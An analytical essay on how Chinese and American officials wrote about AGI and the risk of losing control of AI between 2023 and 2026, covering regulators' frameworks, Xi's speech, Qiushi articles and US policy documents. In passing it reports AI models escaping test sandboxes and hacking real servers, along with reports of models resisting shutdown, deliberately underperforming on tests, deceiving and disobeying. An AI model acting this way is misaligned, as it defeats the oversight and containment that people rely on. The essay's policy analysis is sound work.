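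The H200 shipments that began in August 2026 offer such a test. If most of the chips go to Alibaba, Tencent and their rivals to serve customers, China will have used scarce, good hardware much as the Skeptic would expect. If officials instead take chips from those companies and give them to a single laboratory, they will accept slower growth in the applications that the AI+ plan promotes, which ordinary industrial policy would not explain.

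## How Chinese officials came to write about losing control of AI

China's planners can want useful AI, doubt that AGI is near, and still worry that a very capable system might escape human control. Most of the evidence of that worry comes from offices that don't plan investment. Diplomats and scientists raised it first, the internet regulator included it in a published framework in 2024, and by November 2026 it had reached Xi Jinping and *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal.

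### Diplomats and scientists before 2024

*Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, reviews four Chinese texts from just after ChatGPT appeared. Creemers concluded that the first priority was managing risks to the regime, such as undesirable content and threats to national security. In an article they reviewed, two academics also feared leaks of government data, more crime and mass unemployment. The vice science minister, Wu Zhaohui, did discuss AGI, but as the start of a new industrial revolution. Neither reviewer mentions any concern about people losing control of AI. Four texts are a small sample but a useful baseline.

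Chinese diplomats were already using stronger language abroad. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and a dozen or so similar statements. It also quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI campaigns for international limits on superintelligence and compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so statements pointing the other way are missing.

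Chinese scientists were meanwhile discussing the subject with foreign colleagues. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. A Tsinghua University news item (2026) lists five meetings up to April 2026, including one in Beijing and one in Shanghai. Yao and Zeng also joined the leadership of China's AI safety institute, which opened in February 2025. They could easily have told officials about the idea, but these connections don't prove that any regulator took its wording from them.

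### The regulator's three frameworks

In September 2024 China's national standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260) released an AI safety framework under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The framework guides companies and the drafting of later standards, but it isn't law. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which carries a Reuters report, describes it as China's first explicit description of a future loss of control. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out AI obtaining resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and eventually competing with people for control.

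In the September 2025 version, the drafters added a cause. AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", in Mint's translation, and then do the things listed a year earlier. Regulators who expect gradual progress can plan to step in when a system starts to look dangerous, but a sudden leap might leave them no time. The drafters also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In English, the 2025 scenario sounds somewhat more likely than the 2024 one ("may" instead of "could not be ruled out"), but the translation could explain that.

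In an interpretation that the CAC later posted on its website, an expert went further, explaining that the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and referring to "AI breaking loose". A government website had therefore carried language about human survival before *Qiushi* printed any.

TC260's third version, released on 14 September 2026, no longer treats the danger as purely hypothetical. It says that AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend" of learning, optimisation and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI), and that whether its speed and direction might exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance". MIRI notes that the version also lists deception and disobedience as risks of the models themselves. The document covers industry reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly on tests and breaking out of the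 environments meant to contain them.

The early versions depended on a machine becoming self-aware, which many officials could easily have dismissed as science fiction. The 2026 drafters could point to things that AI companies had already seen their models do. They left open whether people would lose control, and the passages that Reuters, Mint and MIRI quote contain no estimate of when it might happen.

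### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. He said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always remain under human control.

This is the highest-ranking text in the sequence, since it commits the top leadership, but it is also one of the vaguest. In these lines Xi did not mention machines copying themselves or seeking power, and a leader who mainly feared criminals and rogue programs could have approved every word. But "forestall loss of control" is close to the principle the regulator had adopted ten months earlier, so his speechwriters probably drew on the same work.

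Xi then said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint interprets as veiled criticism of American chip export controls. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded that week, Irene Zhang took Xi's opening reference to the Dartmouth workshop, the 1950s American meeting that gave AI its name, as a conciliatory gesture toward the United States. She thought a later passage on inclusiveness and the world's cultures was aimed at developing countries. The host, Jordan Schneider, noticed that Xi was most animated when he talked about open source, which means releasing models for anyone to download.

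In the speech, Xi compared AI to a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily, a milder version of Zhang Jun's 2023 horse comparison. Two days later, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, explained the comparison. Its examples of risk were biased algorithms, narrow news feeds, misuse of data and a widening gap between rich and poor. Official commentators evidently took "steadily" to mean well regulated, and they did not take the speech as a warning about extinction.

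### What *Qiushi* and its sister publications printed in 2026

Coverage of AI in *Qiushi* had not been growing more alarmed. In May it published an article by Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, titled as a guide to the frontier of AI and the state of competition. In June its sister journal *Hongqi Wengao* ran a set of essays by scholars, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). One of them, Yang Jianlei, wrote that AI is a tool without consciousness or moral responsibility, and that panic about machines replacing people is a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgment. On 15 July *Qiushi* published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), or "Let technology always be a human tool".

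The tone changed after an accident in America. In mid-July two OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They were apparently looking for material about the test. On 24 July *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?", 2026), an article signed Zhong Yan.

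Zhong wrote that something people had long feared had finally happened. The article explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips because it has no other goal. It cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the opposing opinion of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Zhong reported that more and more people considered the risk real, blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

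On 16 November the journal itself printed a stronger warning. As jacquesthibs summarises it, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

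Both readings can be right, because Sheehan was comparing outlets, while the second reading is about who is committed to what the text says. An article in *Qiushi* ranks below a leader's speech or a State Council document. The journal's editors work for the Party and would be unlikely to print a warning about human survival that they expected the leadership to reject, but leaders can let them print it without adopting it themselves.

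The main texts can be compared on how certain their writers were and what they thought was at stake.

| Date | Issuing body | How likely loss of control seemed | What people might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | TC260, guided by the CAC | Could not be ruled out | Control |
| September 2025 | TC260, guided by the CAC | Possible after a sudden leap | Control (survival, in the expert's interpretation) |
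| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Serious enough to need measures against it | Control |
| September 2026 | TC260 | Open, but self-improvement had begun | Control |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* | Possible in an intelligence explosion | Survival |

Warnings from higher in the system were not always stronger. Xi's is vaguer than the regulator's, and the two texts that mention human survival are a journal article and an expert's commentary. Someone who read only Xi's words would underestimate how specific official writing had become, though reading *Qiushi* alone might give an exaggerated impression of how much the leadership had endorsed.

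### "Explosion" or "burst"

The *Qiushi* writer used the term 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). The usual Chinese for "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), as in Yu Huaxin's column *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026) on the Sina Finance website. Yu explains the standard theory that once AI can do AI research, automated researchers might compress ten years of progress into one year or less, and each generation would build a better successor. *Baozha* describes a bomb exploding, while *baofa* is a looser word that Chinese speakers also use for volcanic eruptions, epidemics breaking out and sales suddenly taking off. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers therefore understood the phrase as an "intelligence burst".

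If "burst" is right, the writer may have meant only that AI could improve very quickly, much as the regulator had written about leaps in 2025. "Explosion" would mean the writer had accepted a particular theory about machines improving themselves, which American AI researchers discuss constantly.

The choice of word matters less here than in the 2023 Politburo readout, where the meaning of the whole sentence depended on one term. The writer in *Qiushi* spelled out the consequences, and a machine with unwanted goals that threatens human survival is just as alarming after a "burst". The regulator had also written openly about recursive self-improvement two months earlier, so officials who followed the subject knew the theory by November.

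### No call to slow down

Although the *Qiushi* article was about human survival, it did not call for slowing AI development. There are several ordinary explanations. The State Council's AI+ plan tells every ministry to spread AI faster, and a Party journal is a poor place to contradict it. Some people at Chinese laboratories told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by Mint, that the technology was still too immature for an existential threat to seem close. Researchers there also said they were months or more behind American laboratories, and a freeze would hurt the country that is behind more because it would lock in its rival's lead.

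The *People's Daily* had already printed a call to slow down, so censorship is not a sufficient explanation. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), published on 9 January, one of the paper's commentators interviewed Zeng Yi about superintelligence. Zeng argued that the usual method of training models, in which people rate their answers, would probably fail to keep a superintelligent system under control. The *People's Daily* text ends with him saying that it was better to slow down slightly and build solid safety foundations than to rush for quick results and lead humanity into irreversible danger.

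A month later, China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. So editors could print a call for a slowdown as long as it was attributed to a scholar.

### Reactions to the American appeals of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development of frontier models. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this appeal, he also asked Washington to keep restricting chip exports, saying a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world. Chinese readers would almost certainly have noticed that his proposal would slow China more than America.

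*Global Times*, a nationalist Party newspaper, had reported the warnings behind the appeals with little hostility. On 10 September it relayed an American report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (story translated in Cowhig 2026, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Three days later, after Amodei's appeal, its editorial writers denounced the proposed slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily*'s editorial writers called it a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to preserve American dominance, and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

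In a less noticed part of its editorial, the *Global Times* also argued that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The *Global Times* rejected the American remedy but used the danger as a reason to include China.

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The *Wall Street Journal* took him to be describing the American calls to slow down. But another Mint report says that Guo was answering a question about whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, and it translates "fearmongering" as "threat narratives". If that report is right, Guo was rejecting the idea that China is a threat, as any foreign ministry would, and was not commenting on whether AI could escape human control. This reading seems likelier, because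 on the same day TC260 released its third framework, with its passages on deception and self-improvement.

People outside government were also hostile to the appeals. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the post, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmist. Liu took AI's progress seriously, but his complaint was about who would own it. He expected AI to match his own programming within a year, and felt that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

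### The state security minister's article

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article in the magazine *China Cyberspace* on 13 September. His main subject was political security, the Party's term for keeping itself in power. He feared that foreigners would use AI to fake videos of senior officials and spread them before anyone could respond. He also discussed espionage, including the secrets Chinese users type into foreign chatbots, and the use of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure.

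Almost everything in Chen's article, as the press reported it, involves a hostile person using AI that works as intended. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) likewise describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. This concern is older than the regulator's and is the one Creemers found in 2023. In Chinese official writing, "control" can mean either people controlling machines or the Party controlling society, so a report that Beijing "fears losing control" because of AI could refer to either.

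Fu Xiaoqiang's November article had a similar emphasis. Fu runs the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the intelligence services, and wrote on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. He complained that institutions lag behind technology, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). He wanted officials to prepare for the worst, but the dangers he described were fake content, biased algorithms, manipulation of the public and chain reactions from cyberattacks. He also wanted the state to use AI to detect such threats.

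### The *PLA Daily* essay

*PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, had discussed control over a smarter machine much earlier, when it published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) on 21 January 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the National Defense University, which trains China's senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the armed forces' first large computer wargaming system.

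They argue that AGI would change war far more than today's AI, partly by speeding up science. It would reduce miscalculation, which causes some wars, but it could also make commanders overconfident. If it favoured the attacker, each side's best defence would be to strike first. They also doubt that it would make a good deterrent. A state would frighten its enemies much less if it refused to let AGI fire weapons, but agreeing would hand life-and-death decisions to a machine. They cite a wargame in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks.

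They repeat Hinton's remark that he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They then ask, "Facing powerful AGI in the future, can we truly control it?" but do not answer. They conclude that China should embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and guard against an adversary using it in a surprise attack. An editor added in an afterword that nobody could halt the technology.

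The essay's English translator sees it as a reason not to assume that China's top leaders never think about AGI. It is good evidence that a respected military thinker took the idea seriously. But it was a signed essay on page 7, and the translator found no follow-up. Military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical subjects such as procurement and using DeepSeek's models. The essay also uses the term loosely. It switches to the English abbreviation "AGI", which suggests that it means human-level AI, but later calls large language models "a representative form of AGI".

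### Disagreement, division of labour or different audiences

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because each body writes about its own job. The CAC regulates AI products, so it writes about how they might fail. The state security ministry looks for foreign agents, so it writes about foreign agents using AI. The foreign ministry responds to foreign critics. Allison's rule that officials "stand where they sit", meaning that their positions reflect the office they hold, would predict these differences even without a dispute between the bodies or a coordinated plan.

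A person can also believe, without contradiction, that AI might escape control, that American companies would like to hold China back, and that China should keep building. Xi expressed all three beliefs in one speech, if his remark about national security was aimed at Washington. Zhong Yan did so in one article on *Qiushi*'s website.

Some differences of emphasis depend on the audience. Many of the statements in MIRI's memo come from speeches at the United Nations, at Davos or at the conference in Shanghai, where sounding responsible helps China win support for its proposals on governing AI. These statements are weaker evidence of what officials tell one another than a framework that companies have to read or a journal for Party members. But *Qiushi*'s warning appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and an editor may have had American readers in mind. The timing may also be a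 coincidence, since the journal comes out twice a month.

Party theorists write for the same readers, so their jobs and audiences can't explain why they differ. Wang Weiguang, a senior Party philosopher, argued in a 2026 article in *Marxist Philosophy* that humanity created AI and "will surely also be capable of controlling it" (translated in Cowhig 2026, *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*). He based this on the doctrine that human thought is a product of society and practice, which machines lack. His view and Yang Jianlei's are hard to reconcile with *Qiushi*'s November warning about human survival, because a tool that people can surely control does not threaten their survival. This disagreement looks real, and the leadership had not settled it in public.

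*Global Times* was still playing down the alarm after the *Qiushi* article. On 23 November the *New York Times* published an opinion piece predicting that China would soon panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, published in *Global Times*, ridiculed the piece as fiction and described public discussion in China as "clear-eyed". *Global Times* defends China's image abroad, so it had good reason to publish this whatever its editors thought about the risk.

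### A change of belief or a change in what editors could print

The *Qiushi* article could mean that senior people had become more worried, or only that editors felt freer to print a worry that some officials already had. The earlier texts support the second explanation, because these ideas had all appeared before November 2026. A Chinese scientist had spoken of extinction at the Security Council in 2023, two military writers had asked in 2025 whether people could control AGI, and the regulator had mentioned human survival in a published text.

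Xi's speech probably made loss of control a safer subject to write about. An editor who would have hesitated over an article on it in June could cite Xi's own words in August. The articles that followed are therefore partly responses to the speech and not fully independent signs of concern. The frameworks of 2024 and 2025 are more independent because they came before it.

There is also some evidence that officials' beliefs changed. The regulator's drafters first described loss of control as a remote possibility and later as a trend they thought had begun, and events had given them good reason. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's models had done in July. People who revise a technical document each year to keep up with accidents probably believe what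 they write. The evidence about the top leadership is weaker, because Xi's statements are consistent with several different beliefs.

### Rules, institutions and budgets so far

Officials had begun to act on the idea months before *Qiushi*'s warning. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk in guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing an agent's improper actions, and let users keep the final say over its decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the world's first. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said at a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, as The Straits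 Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports.

AI agents that delete the wrong files or spend a customer's money are a problem whether or not AI ever threatens humanity, so a government with no interest in AGI might have written the same guidelines. The guidelines are better evidence that officials take present failures seriously than that they expect failures by superintelligent AI.

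China has the means to do more, as the chatbot delays of 2023 showed. In a ChinaTalk interview also titled *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan explained that companies still have to run many tests before releasing a model, but that the overwhelming majority of this work concerns political and social content. He thought the same system could handle AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country could. Testing whether a model deceives its makers would be a further and technically harder step.

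The institutions are newer and their powers less clear. China's AI safety institute is an association with respected scientists among its leaders, and MIRI's memo describes statements from it but no enforcement. On 26 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with a session planned for November, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), an article on the trade site ChinaTechNews. In November Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's record of their meeting gave little detail.

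Budgets show no comparable shift. The state planner cited estimates that investment in computing networks would total 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) from 2026 to 2030, but there seems to be no such official figure for research on keeping AI under control. Xi's warning in October against a disorderly rush into new industries was about waste. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) connects it to underused computing centres and local debt. The clearest promise of money for safety came from a company. Tang Jie of Zhipu said it would spend billions of dollars on "extreme safety governance", including research on how AI reaches its decisions, while also building systems that improve themselves.

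Restricting Chinese models would be a stronger signal of concern than any of this because it would require a greater sacrifice. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Yet Moonshot, a Beijing AI company, then released Kimi K3 for anyone to download, and Xi backed open source in his speech that month. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), in *Global Times*, praised the model as the largest of its kind in the world. In August, Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Nobody can withdraw a model that others have downloaded, so a government deeply afraid of losing control would have had a strong reason to stop the release.

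## What US officials said about AGI in 2024 and 2025, and what was done

American officials often talk to journalists after leaving office, so outsiders can ask them directly what they believed. Ben Buchanan was President Biden's special adviser for AI until January 2025. Six weeks later, the *New York Times* published the columnist Ezra Klein's podcast interview with him, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025). Buchanan's claim was more cautious than the title, and it is unclear how much of the government he could speak for.

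### Buchanan's forecast

Buchanan told Klein that he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's second term. He disliked the term AGI, which he said usually means a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He doubted the world would quite see that in the next four years or so, but he expected something close to it. Such a system would be remarkably broad, outperform humans in some cases, and could take over mentally demanding jobs or key parts of them.

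His evidence was the "trend lines that looked very clear" he had seen while at the White House. He did not explain what the lines measured or how confident they made him. He also said that the heads of AI companies rarely lobbied him for particular policies but kept telling him that powerful AI was coming much sooner than he thought and that he should get ready.

Klein stressed that Buchanan did not work for an AI company, so nobody was paying him to promote the technology. But Buchanan still depended on the companies for much of his information because, as he explained, the Defense Department had not paid for the recent advances in AI. It had paid for the early development of nuclear weapons, spaceflight, radar and the internet, which gave the government its own understanding of them. Biden's officials required the top few AI companies to share the results of their safety tests, and Buchanan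 may have learned things from these that the public didn't know, though he did not say that they had changed his mind.

Buchanan is the only official Klein names as holding this view. Klein said that people from AI companies and from government had come to him independently, over a couple of months, to warn that AGI was about to arrive. That suggests other officials shared Buchanan's view, but people who contact a columnist about AGI are not a representative sample of officials. By then, a new administration had also replaced Buchanan and the rest of Biden's White House. The "government" in the title therefore refers to one named former adviser and an unknown number of anonymous people.

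### Preparations under Biden

Klein asked what officials who believed all this had done about jobs. Buchanan replied that they had consulted economists in 2023 and 2024, but more as an intellectual exercise than a policy one. They did not expect the problem to arise before Biden left office, and thought only Congress could do anything substantial about it. He shared Klein's doubts about retraining and offered no better plan.

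The administration's other measures were also mild. It created an AI Safety Institute, which tested models from companies that agreed to it. It opened talks with China on AI risks, and in its last days it tried to speed up permits for data centres and power plants. The closest it came to regulation was requiring companies to share safety-test results, and Buchanan said some chief executives estimated that this took one day of an employee's work.

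A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a thread also called *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, concluded from this that the government "hasn't a clue". The commenter argued that if officials believed what AI companies were saying, they would nationalise or ban the work before those companies could upend the balance of power. Buchanan answered a milder version of this complaint by saying that someone can see a technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027. He is right, but officials who were nearly certain of AGI within four years would probably have written down some options for mass unemployment, so the lack of them suggests that few people in the White House were that certain.

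Officials may instead have held back from regulating because they wanted American companies to reach AGI first. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes this view in *The AGI Mythology*. It calls the government under both Biden and Trump a "chief enabler" of American companies in the race to AGI and counts regulatory inaction among the government's tools. Because critics can interpret light regulation as either disbelief in AGI or commitment to it, it is not strong evidence of either.

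### The national security memorandum of October 2024

The best written evidence of the Biden administration's view is the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. It contains orders and deadlines for the armed forces, the intelligence services and several departments. The public text does not include the words "AGI" or "superintelligence", but there is also a classified annex.

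The memorandum is about frontier models, which the drafters defined as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from a Washington think tank, the drafters mostly ignored older kinds of AI such as face recognition. They wrote that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating", so AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". Buchanan, who helped produce the memorandum, sounded much surer a little over four months later.

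One of Biden's orders shows that officials were thinking about more than better chatbots. He gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. The testers were to check whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. They were also to check whether it could behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. Officials who thought of AI only as a tool would have had little reason to add the last two checks.

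It is harder to tell how the drafters expected advanced AI to affect war. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of expert reactions published by Georgetown's CSET, one expert saw a fear of strategic surprise in the memorandum but noted that the White House had not specified the military applications that frontier AI would make possible. The annex may contain more, but its stated subject is sensitive matters such as countering adversaries' use of AI, which officials would need to address with or without AGI.

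Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning more fully when he launched the memorandum at the National War College. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2024), he said that experts disagreed widely about what would happen next. Some expected capabilities to grow exponentially and produce one of the most significant technological shifts in history, possibly well within the decade. Others thought that progress had stalled or soon would, and that the important work would be applying existing AI. Sullivan did not choose between these views, and said he had to make sure the government was ready for "every scenario along the spectrum".

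This position was coherent and explains the memorandum better than Buchanan's forecast does. A government that gives AGI a one-in-five chance has good reason to test models for dangerous abilities and protect AI companies from spies, but little reason to use the word "AGI" in an order that sceptics in a dozen agencies have to carry out. Sullivan had been thinking this way for some time. In 2022 he ran a classified planning exercise on an AI race with China that included the possible arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. In a February 2026 PBS interview, he discussed an article he had co-written on competing with China that included AGI in one of its eight scenarios.

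Sullivan was more urgent in an interview three days before he left office. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that if the government failed to handle AI well, the results could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", and gave as examples the spread of powerful weapons, lost jobs and misinformation. He also said he was not an "AI doomer". The Axios reporters, who had also spoken privately with other senior Biden officials, wrote that those officials cared most about keeping China from winning. That concern would have been reasonable even if they had expected only much better software for soldiers and spies.

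Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before Trump's inauguration and gave agencies 90 days or more for most of the tasks that had deadlines, including all of the testing. Whether most of the work would be done therefore depended on the Trump administration, which had not written the memorandum.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Four weeks after the memorandum, a congressional commission used the term "AGI", which the White House had avoided. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission (USCC) wanted AI, cloud and data-centre companies to get multiyear contracts. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI projects a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers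 to fill those orders before others.

Congress set up the USCC in 2000 to advise it on China. The commission has no power to spend money or give orders, so it would lose little if AGI turned out to be far away. All 12 members voted for the report, but they voted on all 32 recommendations together, on subjects from cheap parcels to biotechnology, so a member who doubted that AGI was near could easily have voted yes. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI strategy, called the commission well respected in Washington and wrote that its AGI recommendation made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once.

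The commission made a weak case that China was racing the United States to AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. But the commission's report, which is nearly 800 pages long, discusses AGI only in the passages that recommend the American programme. Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), found that China was investing heavily in AI with "mixed success", and that the United States led in AI models and computing power. The commissioners mentioned "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models in China, and pointed out that China had built an atomic bomb through a national project in the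 1960s. The bomb project shows that Beijing can run such a programme, but not that it was running one for AGI, and its later plans and spending gave little sign of one.

Critics also doubted that the drafters understood the technology. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes the company OpenAI as a model. These mistakes don't affect the argument much, but the inconsistent definition of AGI is a more serious problem. The report describes AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first description could fit a system with the abilities of a competent office worker, while the second is close to superintelligence, so Congress could not have known which it was funding or when to stop.

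The commissioners also proposed no way of controlling such a system, and did not discuss whether announcing a race might start one. A similar warning led to an American arms buildup in the late 1950s, when politicians said there was a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. Buchanan, who studied this kind of mutual misunderstanding as an academic, told Klein he was sure that the United States and China misunderstood each other at some level about AI, but he did not regret the controls on selling AI chips to China.

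The recommendation shows that AGI had become a respectable subject in Congress by late 2024, and that some of Congress's advisers wanted America to build it. It is poor evidence about China, and only slightly better evidence about what Biden's departments thought. Helberg's later career is another reason not to assume that either administration held a single view. He became an under secretary of state under Trump, whose AI advisers were publicly dismissing the idea that AGI was near.

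### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

Trump repealed Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but he had not repealed the memorandum when Buchanan spoke to Klein. The new administration first explained its attitude to a foreign audience in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance spoke at the same Paris summit as von der Leyen. Vance complained that people at such conferences were often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". He wanted to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned European governments against tight regulation of American companies.

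Vance also said that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings. Taken literally, this rules out the main economic effect people expect from AGI, but politicians who favour a new technology nearly always say this about jobs, whatever they expect to happen. Buchanan told Klein he agreed with much of the speech, including its emphasis on workers and American leadership, though he rejected the idea that safety and opportunity were opposed. The speech is good evidence that the administration disliked AI regulation, but very weak evidence of when it expected AGI.

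The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a better guide to the government's attitude because it recommends more than 90 actions for departments to take. Most are meant to remove regulations, build data centres and power plants, and sell American AI to allies. The plan does not use the term "AGI". It compares AI to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, which clearly implies enormous change, but it does not forecast what models will be able to do by any date.

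The plan still addressed safety. It recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Sullivan, who harshly criticised Trump's AI policy in general, told The Verge that the plan continued Biden's approach to biological weapons. He also credited the administration with recognising the importance of AI and giving it high-level attention. The two administrations' written policies differed less than Vance's speech suggested on the issues that matter most if AI becomes very capable.

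### Sacks and Krishnan on imminent AGI

The administration made its clearest statements about AGI in August 2025, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that forecasts of a "rapid take-off" to AGI had been wrong. He pointed out that the leading models had similar test scores and that companies kept overtaking each other. If one model had started to improve itself, he argued, its owner should have moved well ahead of the others. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had effectively been proven wrong.

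Sacks had a reasonable argument against one forecast, in which a single company's AI rapidly pulls far ahead of all others. But close competition is just as compatible with several companies reaching AGI at about the same time. One disappointing release was far too little evidence for Krishnan's conclusion, and progress over the next sixteen months undermined it.

The two men probably meant what they said, since they had risked their reputations on a claim that could soon be proved wrong, and many of the AI executives they dealt with disagreed with them. But both wanted to prevent new regulation, which seems less urgent if AGI is not coming soon. Their belief may have shaped their policy, or it may have appealed to them because it supported a policy they already wanted.

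Buchanan told Klein that Sacks had taken over his job. Within five months, the former and current holders of roughly the same post had told the public nearly opposite things about AGI. If where you stand depends on where you sit, as Allison's saying goes, the two men should have agreed more, because both advised a president on AI and had access to the same companies. In this case the person mattered more than the post, so an analyst who wanted to know "the White House view" of AGI needed to ask again after each change of staff. Trump's advisers also disagreed among themselves in 2026.

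### Congress's order to the Pentagon

In December 2025, four months after Krishnan had declared the idea of imminent AGI disproven, Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. The annual defence act for 2026 requires the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, lead the committee. It must study how AI might develop toward AGI and what rivals such as China and Russia are doing about it, and draw up a policy for adopting and controlling systems more advanced than existing ones.

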